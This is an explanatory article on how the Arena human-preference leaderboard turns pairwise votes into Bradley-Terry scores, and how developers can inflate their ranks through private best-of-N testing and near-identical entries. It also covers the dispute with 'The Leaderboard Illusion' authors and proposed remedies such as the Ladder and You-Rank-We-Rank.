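# How AI developers adapt models to public human-preference leaderboards, and what those leaderboards reward

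## How votes become a ranking and why developers care about it

Human-preference leaderboards are websites that rank AI models by user votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and picks the better one. The site turns many of these choices into a score for each model. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, though similar rankings exist for images and video. The largest of these leaderboards is Arena, which was called Chatbot Arena and LMArena before 2026. Its text ranking of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Developers, the companies and groups that build and enter models, quote their ranks when they launch a model, and some adjust their models with the ranking in mind. Whether these adjustments make a model more useful or only better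 at winning votes depends a good deal on how the leaderboard collects and counts the votes.

The research group LMSYS started Arena with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2023. By March 2024, Arena had collected over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models (LMSYS, 2024). Two postdoctoral researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, turned the project into a company in April 2025 with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena took its present name in January 2026.

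### From prompt to vote

One comparison is a *battle*, which Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes step by step. The user types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models from its pool and shows both answers without the models' names. The user can ask the same pair follow-up questions and votes when ready. The names appear only after the vote, and the next prompt goes to a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the user has seen the names and votes from the mode where users choose the two models themselves. This keeps a brand's reputation from affecting the result, unless voters can guess the model from its writing.

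Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of single-model chat sessions into battles, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that votes from these battles have counted since 12 May. These battles bring in longer and harder prompts, with more coding, but they also introduced two new biases. Users tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the same organisation as the one they had just been talking to.

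A fixed test, by contrast, has questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) explains that such tests cannot measure how well a model writes when no single right answer exists. Head-to-head voting is one way to fill that gap. Users keep bringing new prompts, so a developer cannot simply memorise the questions, though it can learn what kinds tend to come up. The vote is the only standard, so voters are free to prefer a wrong answer. An Arena score also describes a model's record against the others in the pool, whereas a model that gets 80% on a fixed test this year will get about 80% on it next year.

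### From votes to a score

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper in which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues presented the platform, ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for contests between pairs. It gives each competitor a single number for strength and derives from two such numbers the chance that one competitor beats the other:

P(i beats j) = exp(Ri) / (exp(Ri) + exp(Rj))

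Here Ri and Rj are the strengths of models i and j, and exp is the exponential function. Equal strengths give a probability of one half. Adding the same amount to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between strengths matter.

Arena cannot observe the strengths directly, so it estimates them by maximum likelihood. It chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable under the formula, by maximising the sum over all battles of log P(winner beats loser). This is the same calculation as a logistic regression that predicts the winner from which two models competed, and Chiang and colleagues describe the scores in those terms. In the plain version of the fit, each model's predicted number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number of wins. A model that wins sixty of a hundred battles therefore scores higher if its opponents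 were strong than if they were weak.

In the last step, Arena converts the strengths to a scale resembling chess ratings by multiplying each one by 400/ln(10), about 173.7, and adding a constant. If one model beats another in 64 of 100 battles, their strengths differ by ln(64/36), or 0.575, which converts to 100 points. In general, a lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 15 points gives about 52%, 56 points about 58%, and 100 points about 64%. Leads can be added, so if a third model leads the winner in this example by 56 points, it leads the loser by 156 and has an expected win rate of 71% against it, even if no battle has paired them.

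Arena once used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates ratings after each game by an amount that depends on a setting the operator chooses. The Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order does not matter.

Arena adds terms to the fit to remove unwanted influences from the scores. One term accounts for the advantage of the left-hand answer in the converted chats, another accounts for the advantage of a familiar developer, and style control estimates the effects of length and formatting in the same way. Arena also reweights the battles because it draws some models more often than others. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling rates. A model with few battles still gets a less certain score.

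A single score per model cannot show that a model wins on code and loses on poetry, and the overall score is an average over whatever visitors happen to ask. Partly for this reason, Arena also publishes separate rankings by category. Coding made up 19% of the first 1.5 million votes, according to Chiang and colleagues.

### How close the leaders are

The top ten models in the text ranking on 22 November 2026 were within 26 points of each other. The right-hand column shows the win rate that the formula gives for each gap.

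| Rank | Model | Developer | Arena score | Expected win rate of the top model against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,520 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1,512 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,512 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 | 53% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 | 53% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1,503 | 53% |
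| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1,502 | 54% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1,502 | 54% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1,501 | 54% |

Users comparing the first-ranked model with the tenth would prefer the tenth almost half the time. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena lists as offering solid performance at a hundredth of the price, was 91 points behind the leader, so it should win about 37% of the battles between them.

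Gaps this small are hard to measure. If two models split their battles 51 to 49, it takes about 9,600 battles between them for a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split. The joint fit reduces this problem but does not remove it, because it also uses each model's battles against other models. Arena therefore publishes a 95% interval with each score. If it collected its votes afresh many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true score. A slightly earlier version of the Arena table put the leading Google model at 1,526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes and the second at 1,522 ± 5 on 20,779.

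Since November 2025, Arena has also converted the intervals into a *rank spread*, the best and worst ranks a model could plausibly hold. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. In that earlier table, the leader's spread was 1 to 3, and the tenth-place model's was 4 to 21.

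These intervals account only for random variation in the votes. They do not account for choices of method, such as how to treat ties. When Arena leaves out tied votes, the spread of scores across the same top ten grows from 29 points to 36. The intervals also do not account for the possibility that voters as a group prefer the wrong things.

A model's rank can change much more than its score. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 entered in third place in early September with a score of 1,504 ± 11 on 2,906 votes. Eleven weeks later it had 1,502 points and was in ninth place, mostly because newcomers had placed above it. A gain of a few points, whatever its source, can likewise lift a developer's model past half a dozen rivals.

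### What a rank is worth

Developers have good reason to want those few points. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena ranks in their launch announcements. xAI published its own figure for Grok 4.1 Thinking, a score of 1,483, according to LLM Stats' *LMArena Text Leaderboard*. When Gemini 3 Pro took first place in the text, web development and vision rankings, the education company DeepLearning.AI ran the headline *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. By November 2026, Gemini 3 Pro stood 24th and Grok 4.1 Thinking 60th. Most of the publicity value of a rank seems to come in the weeks around a launch, when a model has the fewest votes and the widest interval.

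Not every developer speaks well of the ranking. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta called many such benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and gave the example of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it considered a great model but which was nowhere near the top. Meta still enters its models, and had three of the top fifteen in November 2026.

In June 2026, Angelopoulos reported in *$100M in eight months* over 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes across all of Arena's rankings. By October, the company said it had tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

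Arena's paying customers include the companies it ranks. When it became a company, it admitted that it had not yet "fully worked out the business model". In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives businesses and model developers detailed analysis of how Arena's users respond to their models. By December sales were running at $30 million a year, and by June 2026 at $100 million. Customers pay for what they use, so these figures are annual rates based on current sales, not the value of signed subscriptions.

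Arena raised $100 million from investors in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the January round valued the company at $1.7 billion, three times its valuation seven months earlier. In October 2026, Arena raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026).

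Arena has a conflict of interest because it sets the rules under which models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete, and it has a reason to please these companies because it sells services to them. A subtler problem is that its analysis of what users like can help a developer build a better assistant, but is also what a developer needs to climb Arena's ranking. Angelopoulos told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as the data-labelling firms that help developers with post-training, the stage of training that shapes a model's manner and skills as an assistant. In April 2025 a group of competitors alleged that Arena's work with selected developers had helped those developers game the ranking. Arena has vehemently denied this, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*.

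Arena argues that the world needs a neutral third party and that its public evaluation is open to inspection. The site is free to use. To be ranked, a model must be publicly available and collect enough votes, at least 1,000 and usually more. These rules are the same whether or not the model's developer is a customer. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it does not stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result. In December 2025 Arena released Arena-Rank, the code that computes its rankings, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. It also publishes part of its data and a log of changes to the method.

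An outsider can rerun the fit on the public votes and check whether the published method produces the published kind of result. But the example that comes with Arena-Rank uses a file of about 140,000 votes, a small fraction of the millions behind the text ranking, and outsiders can learn little from the code about how the votes were produced. The promise to finish every test covers only public models. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model while it is still being tested under a code name, and Arena shares those results only with the developer.

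### How developers can respond

A developer that wants a higher rank can:

- build a better model, and let the votes follow;
- test many variants of a model in private and publish the one that scores best;
- enter several near-identical models, so that more than one has a chance at a high place;
- tune the length, formatting and tone of answers to what voters like;
- train on the prompts and votes that come from the leaderboard itself.

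## Testing many variants in private and publishing the best

Near the end of post-training, a developer usually has several candidate models. They differ in training data or settings, and each does slightly better than the others on some tests. Private testing on Arena lets the developer see which one voters like best. It can also raise the published score even if the models don't improve, because the highest of several uncertain scores is usually too high.

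### How a private test runs

LMSYS (2024) set out the procedure for testing unreleased models in March. Arena adds the model under an anonymous label, and it enters battles like any other. The test continues until the score settles or the developer withdraws the model. Arena then sends the developer the score and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and removes the model from the site. A developer can test ten variants at once this way and release only the one that scored best, so the public ranking shows only that model and its score.

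Voters see the code names, and a few become known, but most variants disappear without any announcement. An anonymous image model code-named "nano-banana" appeared on 12 August 2025 and quickly became the most-voted model in Arena's history, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026). Google released it two weeks later, and LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?* identifies it as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

### What the best of N gains

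Suppose a developer tests N variants that voters like equally well. Each score is the true value plus a random error with standard error s, and the developer keeps the variant with the highest score.

With two variants, the higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is right on the whole, so the bias comes from the gap. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of 1.41s, and the average size of a normally distributed error is 0.80 times its standard deviation. Half of 0.80 × 1.41s is 0.56s. For any N, the expected excess is c(N) × s, where

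c(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. This gives 1.54 for ten variants and 2.0 for 27. The factor grows slowly, and stays below √(2 ln N), so the first few variants bring most of the gain.

The size of s depends on the number of votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) derive a standard error of about 347/√n Arena points for a model with n votes against equally strong opponents. For 4,273 votes, this implies a 95% interval of about ±10 points, which matches what Arena published for a leading model with that many votes. The table shows by how many Arena points the best score exceeds the true score on average, at Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes and at 3,000.

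| Equal variants tested | Excess in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each (s = 11.0) | With 3,000 votes each (s = 6.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

In the ranking of 22 November 2026, an extra 13 points would have moved the tenth-placed model up to third.

### Luck and real differences

Real variants are not equally good. Suppose their true scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of t. The measured scores then vary by √(t² + s²), and the winner leads the average variant by c(N) × √(t² + s²). On average, a share s² / (t² + s²) of that lead is luck, and the rest is a real difference in how much voters like the variant. For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each:

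| Spread of true scores (t) | Winner's measured lead | Part due to luck | Part that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 42 | 4 | 38 |

When the variants differ substantially, luck accounts for less of the gain from publishing the best one than real differences in how much voters like them. New votes after release remove the part due to luck, because errors in new battles are as likely to be negative as positive. The rest of the gain remains, since new voters share the tastes of the earlier ones.

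The variant that voters really do prefer isn't necessarily the most useful one. Choosing by votes picks the more accurate variant if the variants differ mostly in how often they make mistakes that voters notice, but it picks the longer or friendlier one if they differ mostly in length or friendliness. A developer can therefore end up with a model adapted to voters' tastes without training any variant for that purpose.

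How fast a score's excess due to luck disappears depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from the test. If it keeps them and adds new ones, the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the test votes' share of the total. A 13-point excess from 3,000 test votes would still be about 8 points after 2,000 new votes, and would take 27,000 to fall to about 1 point. If Arena discards the test votes, the excess disappears immediately, but a score based on only 2,000 new votes has an interval of ±15 points.

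### What Singh and colleagues counted

Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose models compete on Arena, and they declare this interest in the paper. Their audit covers January 2024 to April 2025 and combines several data sources, which together include 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers.

Arena removes private battles from the data it releases, so the researchers used a script to find the private variants. From January to March 2025, the script took part in about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all. It asked both models who they were and who had trained them, then voted and recorded the names that Arena revealed. When a code-named model consistently named one company, the researchers assigned it to that company. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ranking.

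"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main ranking. It reports another 16 from Meta on the separate ranking for models that read images, bringing Meta's total to 43. The makers of 14 variants could not be identified, and the paper reports none from academic laboratories. Meta's tests came just before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

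A model's answer about its own origin can be wrong. Some code-named systems' answers identified them as ChatGPT when they were Arena's own experiments in passing prompts on to other companies' models, and the researchers had to correct these by hand. Cohere Labs also revised its figures for Google after publication, according to The Logic. The count covers only three months, including the run-up to a large Meta launch, so it is weak evidence of how Meta compares with its rivals over a normal year. But Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its published reply, and it confirmed that it had "helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4" in a statement quoted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

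Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began before the period their data covers. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th, and another Google model on the 21st. They think a company is unlikely to top the ranking twice in about a week unless it is testing several variants at once. The timing is suggestive, but Google could also have finished two models at about the same time.

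### How large is the advantage?

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulating a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. In the body of their paper, the best of 20 variants scores about 50 points above the average. A summary box gives about 100 points for ten variants, which is inconsistent with the figure in the body.

Arena published a reply rejecting the 100-point figure. It objects that the researchers chose the variance of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this variance alone determines the result. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, adds that the simulation fails to separate luck from real differences between variants. Arena argues that the effect of luck fades as new votes come in, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real Arena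 data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The two sides hardly disagree about the effect of luck. For the same case of 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes, an appendix by Singh and colleagues gives 17.7 points using the upper bound √(2 ln N), while the exact factor gives 14. They disagree about real differences between variants. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, four times what luck produces at 3,000 votes. Nobody has published how much a developer's variants really differ, but Arena could calculate it from the scores of the variants that developers withdrew.

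The researchers also tried the practice on Arena itself in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, as if they were different models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

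Arena replied that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. This is correct, since with the reported intervals, two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, and a difference of 17 is not unusual. But a developer that can choose which score to keep can benefit from noise alone. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real preference among voters, though this is only one pair of models from one company.

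Singh and colleagues also simulate a weaker family of models overtaking a stronger one because its developer tests many variants and the rival enters only one. The ranking is wrong if the weaker family wins by luck. But if its variants differ in quality, the released model may well be the one that voters prefer, even though the developer's other variants were worse. In that case, the rival's complaint is about unequal access to testing rather than an inaccurate score.

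### Who could test, and what stayed hidden

According to Singh and colleagues, an unstated policy let a few preferred developers test many variants. Arena answers that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as Arena has capacity for. It argues that larger companies test more because they develop more models.

The 2024 rules describe private testing, but only for a single unreleased model. A later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, allows every developer to test several variants, and when Arena replied to the paper it was still promising to state this explicitly. A small developer could have read the rules in 2024 without learning that its rivals were testing dozens of variants. Arena also points out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of these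 must have been the entries for the experiments above, but they do show that a developer who knew to ask could get several tests.

The other charge is that developers can hide bad results. Arena's first response, which Willison quotes, was that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, so nobody can simply report their highest test score. This answer disappointed Willison because it doesn't address the paper's point. The rule prevents a developer from advertising one variant's score and releasing another, but a developer can still test 27 variants and release the one with the highest score.

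### Sampling and quiet removal

Private variants also compete with public models for battles. Singh and colleagues measured each model's daily share of the battles they collected. Each developer's highest share for a single model was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3% for Reka, a small start-up. Google's 34% came from a code-named variant, "enigma", which appeared in 52 of 152 battles that day.

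A daily maximum is a best-of-N figure, so a company with twenty models on the site has many more chances of an unusually high day than a company with one. Such luck exaggerates the typical difference, but it cannot explain the gap between a 3% share and a 34% share. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. Even with Arena's reweighting, the extra battles make a score more precise and give the developer more data from users.

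The researchers also found that Arena had stopped showing most older models without announcing it. Of the 243 public models, 205 averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025, but Arena's published code listed only 47 as retired. Counting both announced and unannounced removals, Arena had dropped 80% of proprietary models, 88% of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and 89% of fully open-source ones.

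Arena disputed a related figure, that open-source models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about whether to count open-weight models such as Llama. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of Arena's data and open-weight models another 29.7%, a total close to Arena's number.

Removing a model can distort the scores of those that remain, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that models' relative strengths stay the same. In one of the paper's simulations, four models compete while the prompts shift from one kind of task to another. Model D loses to model B 90% of the time on the first task but beats it 80% of the time on the second. If D leaves halfway through, B keeps its early wins and never faces D on the second task, which changes the final ranking. Such a sharp reversal is unlikely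 between general-purpose chatbots, so the effect on Arena is probably smaller.

The Bradley-Terry model also requires every group of models to have both won and lost against the rest. Otherwise the votes cannot determine how far apart the groups are. In a second simulation, with seven models and few pairings between them, the fitted ranking had four of the seven in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues warn that removing many models could break up Arena's network of battles in this way, but they do not show that it has. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list of them.

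### The policy in late 2026

As of late October 2026, Arena's policy still lets developers test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and withdraw any of them before release. Arena sets no limit on the number of variants and does not publish how many a developer tested. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model.

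The main change is in how Arena treats votes cast before a model's release. At the time of the dispute, Arena ranked a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so published scores included the votes the developer had used to choose the model. In its reply, Arena promised to mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the 2026 policy, Arena now marks the score of every privately tested model as preliminary after release until there are "enough" fresh votes, but does not specify how many. It also does not say whether it then drops the test votes or keeps them in the total.

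Arena can drop old votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its rankings using only votes cast since 1 July, without giving a reason in its changelog. Doing the same for every privately tested model would remove the luck completely. Labelling scores as preliminary is a weaker remedy, because the inflated score remains in the weeks around the launch.

The rules on identity are stricter. A developer can have a score published at launch, before general release, if it makes the model available for direct chat on Arena and publicly commits to a full release within two weeks. It must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has been retested. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* already included these conditions. It also named new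 and leading models as examples of those Arena might show more often. The October text mentions only "adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", which makes unequal sampling harder for outsiders to check.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score, including those of withdrawn variants, and limiting private testing, for example to three variants at a time. With three equal variants and 3,000 votes each, luck adds about 5 points to the best score, compared with 13 for 27 variants. If the variants really differ by 20 points, the winner's lead over the average falls from 42 points with 27 variants to 18 with three. A limit on simultaneous tests would only slow a determined developer, who could test three variants and then three more. A limit per launch, which the paper also proposes, would prevent this.

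Arena sees less need for limits on private testing because it considers selection by votes useful. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it argues that if testing helps developers give millions of people what they prefer, that is a good thing. This is true to the extent that people's votes reflect what is good for them. A limit would reduce the effect of luck on scores, but it would also reduce selection for whatever voters like, good or bad.

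### Would a Ladder help?

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, had a similar problem before chatbot leaderboards did. Teams submit predictions for examples whose correct answers are hidden, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Teams can submit many times and use each score to guess at the hidden answers.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how easily a team can raise its score by selecting among many submissions when every answer is yes or no. The team submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guess does much better than chance on the leaderboard's examples, though the team has learned nothing that would help on new ones. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, ran a version of this attack on 1,000 hidden answers and raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

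Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases less information. The organiser chooses a margin and keeps each team's best score so far. When a new submission arrives:

1. The organiser scores it on the hidden answers.
2. If it beats the team's previous best by more than the margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise the organiser shows the previous best again, and the team learns only that it has not improved enough.

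Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 a team can see at most about a hundred improvements, however often it submits, which limits what it can learn about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n hidden answers, the error of the published best score grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Under the attack on an ordinary leaderboard, the error grows like √(k/n), which is far worse when k is large.

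They also give a version that sets the margin automatically, requiring an improvement of about one standard error over the previous best. It ranked 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest nearly the same as the original method did, so it did little harm to honest competitors. Zheng later found that a team could attack this version by swapping two answers at a time, and recommended a fixed margin instead.

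The Ladder would help Arena less than it helps Kaggle, because it protects a fixed set of hidden answers that competitors use repeatedly. On Arena, each variant gets new prompts and new voters, so a developer cannot work out a hidden answer key from its scores. A developer can still benefit from luck by publishing the best-scoring of N variants, and the Ladder cannot fully remove that advantage. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n hidden answers, no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even when the competitor fixes all its submissions in advance. The advantage from choosing among N equally good variants grows in the same way, as √(log N / v), where v is the number of votes.

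At 3,000 votes, the difference between two variants' scores has a standard error of about 9 Arena points, so requiring a margin of two standard errors would mean a lead of about 18 points. Most lucky winners would fall short of that, but so would most real improvements, because the leading models' scores are so close together.

Arena would also have to apply the Ladder to each developer as a whole. Zheng proves that the number of hidden answers needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. If a competitor uses a new account for every submission, the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard. Giving every variant a new code name would have the same effect. Arena knows which developer is behind each code name, so it could keep one record per developer. It would also have to stop sharing votes and conversations from the tests, because a developer could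 use them to compare its variants without seeing the scores.

Counting only votes cast after release would be a simpler way to remove the luck, and it wouldn't hide real improvements. When variants really differ, though, neither method affects the larger part of the gain. A variant that leads the other variants by 38 points because voters like its manner would exceed an 18-point margin and keep its lead in new votes.

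## Entering several near-identical models

If Arena counted only votes cast after release, private testing would no longer inflate scores through luck. But a developer could still publish two copies of one model under different names and advertise whichever ranked higher, because the copies would collect separate votes and their random errors would differ. Singh and colleagues entered two identical Cohere models, and random error put them several places apart.

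Entering near-identical models can benefit a developer even if every voter is sincere and the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes perfectly. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when it benefits the developer and propose a ranking method that removes most of the gain.

### Why an extra copy pays

In their model, each developer has a fixed set of distinct AI models and decides how many copies of each to enter. Every pair of entries gets s votes, and the site cannot identify copies. A developer earns a payoff for each ranking that one of its entries tops, weighted by how much the developer cares about that ranking. The weights add up to one. Rankings might cover all models, only open-weight models, or only models below a certain price. A developer that gives the overall ranking a weight of 0.7 and the open-weight ranking 0.3 earns 0.3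 if it tops only the open-weight one. Including several rankings can explain why developers enter models that cannot win overall. OpenAI, for example, released open-weight models in August 2025 that were clearly weaker than its flagship.

Only the developer's best entry in each ranking counts, so a copy that does badly costs nothing. A copy has two effects on the developer's chances:

- The "lottery ticket" effect is the extra random draw. The copy's votes have their own errors, so the developer gets another chance at a lucky score. This effect always helps.
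- The "new competitor" effect comes from the new battles between the copy and everyone else. These shift all the fitted scores a little, which can help or hurt.

The new-competitor effect is small because the Bradley-Terry fit accounts for the strength of each opponent. Hays and colleagues prove that with m models and s votes per pair, the extra entry changes the probability of an outcome, such as a given model coming first, by at most C/√m + C_m/√s, where C is a constant and C_m depends only on m. With many models and enough votes per pair, the benefit of the extra draw outweighs this effect.

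The theorem applies to *competitive* models. A model is competitive if, on rankings that matter enough to its developer, it has a reasonable chance of coming first and there is a reasonable chance that none of the developer's entries does. With enough models and enough votes per pair, entering one more copy of a competitive model always raises the developer's expected payoff. The theorem does not specify how large the gain is or how many votes are enough.

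More votes leave fewer models competitive, which is consistent with the theorem. Suppose a model is truly 10 Arena points weaker than its only rival. With 3,000 votes each, it has a 13% chance of ranking higher by luck. With 30,000 each, the chance is about 0.02%, so entering a few copies would barely help.

### How much copies can gain

Hays and colleagues give a simple example with n developers, each with one model of the same quality. Each has a 1/n chance of first place. If one developer enters k copies and the others enter one each, its chance rises to

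k / (k + n − 1)

With ten developers, a single entry has a 10% chance and five copies have 36%. To reach 90%, the developer needs 81 copies.

All the models in this example are equally good, so no ranking puts a worse model above a better one. But entering copies of a weaker model can also lift it above a stronger one. The right-hand column of the table shows this for a model 10 points weaker than a single rival, assuming that each entry gets 3,000 votes and that errors are independent.

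| Copies entered | Chance of first place against nine equal rivals | Chance that the best copy outranks one rival that is 10 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13% |
| 2 | 18% | 22% |
| 5 | 36% | 36% |
| 10 | 53% | 48% |

If every developer enters the same number of copies, the advantage disappears. Ten equal developers with five copies each are back to a 10% chance apiece. But the votes that used to go to ten entries are now split among 50. Each entry gets a fifth as many, so the standard errors are more than twice as large and the ranking is less accurate.

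### Simulations with Arena's scores

Hays and colleagues simulated how much entering copies of a model would improve its rank on Arena. They treated Arena's published scores of 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and generated artificial votes from the Bradley-Terry formula, using each ranking's average number of votes per pair of models. They then added one to five clones of a model, refitted the scores and recorded the rank of its best copy. They repeated this for every model in several of Arena's largest rankings.

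Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. Further clones added slightly smaller gains. The largest gains were in the rankings for coding, expert prompts and multi-turn conversations, where one clone lifted some models by about eight places on average. These rankings had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Gains in the main text ranking were much smaller because it had more votes per pair.

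Models gained most where many others had almost the same score, because a few lucky points could then move a model past several of them. The best and worst models gained little. A model that never ranks below third cannot rise more than two places, and scores are further apart at both ends of the ranking. A clone is therefore more useful for moving from 15th place to 8th than for reaching first, at least when the leader is well ahead. At the time of the study, the first-ranked model was expected to win 58% of its battles against the 20th.

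The simulation assumes, in Arena's favor, that voters follow the formula exactly. It also treats the published scores as exact. Errors in those scores spread them out, so the models' true strengths are probably closer together, which would make cloning more effective. However, the simulation gives each clone a full set of new votes. On the real site, a clone would share a limited supply of votes with the other entries, though adding one clone to hundreds of models would hardly change how many votes each receives.

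Copies also become less useful as votes accumulate. The scores of two identical models differ by about 7 points on average at 3,000 votes each, and by about 2 at 30,000. A reader who checks Arena's rank spread would see that the copies' intervals overlap, but a developer announcing a new model is more likely to quote the single rank.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

Merging the data for duplicates before fitting the scores solves the problem only for exact copies. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) considers the same problem for AI answers that people compare during training, where swapping one adjective for a synonym is enough to keep an answer from being merged. A developer could likewise avoid merging by changing a model's parameters slightly, and Arena cannot inspect the parameters of most proprietary models anyway.

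Hays and colleagues' method, You-Rank-We-Rank, does not need to identify clones. It works in three steps:

1. Each developer submits a list of its own models in order, best first.
2. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes as usual.
3. The site lowers each model's score to the lowest fitted score among that model and all those its developer placed above it.

Suppose a developer enters two copies, A and B, of a model whose true score is 1,500, and places A first. By chance, one copy scores 1,507 and the other 1,493, and each is equally likely to get the higher score.

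| Fitted score of A | Fitted score of B | Best score in the ordinary ranking | Corrected scores of A and B | Best corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,507 | 1,493 | 1,507 | 1,507 and 1,493 | 1,507 |
| 1,493 | 1,507 | 1,507 | 1,493 and 1,493 | 1,493 |

In the ordinary ranking, the developer's best score is 1,507 either way. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, it averages 1,500, the same as a single copy would get. B can never score higher than A, which the developer placed first, so the developer's best score is always A's. The developer has to choose which copy to place first without knowing which will be lucky, so entering B doesn't give it an extra chance at a high score.

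Taking the minimum is essential. In 2023, the machine-learning conference ICML tried a related scheme in which authors ranked their own papers, but that approach averages scores that contradict the author's order. With averaging, both copies in the table's second row would get 1,500. The developer's best score would then average 1,503.5, so the developer would still benefit from entering a copy.

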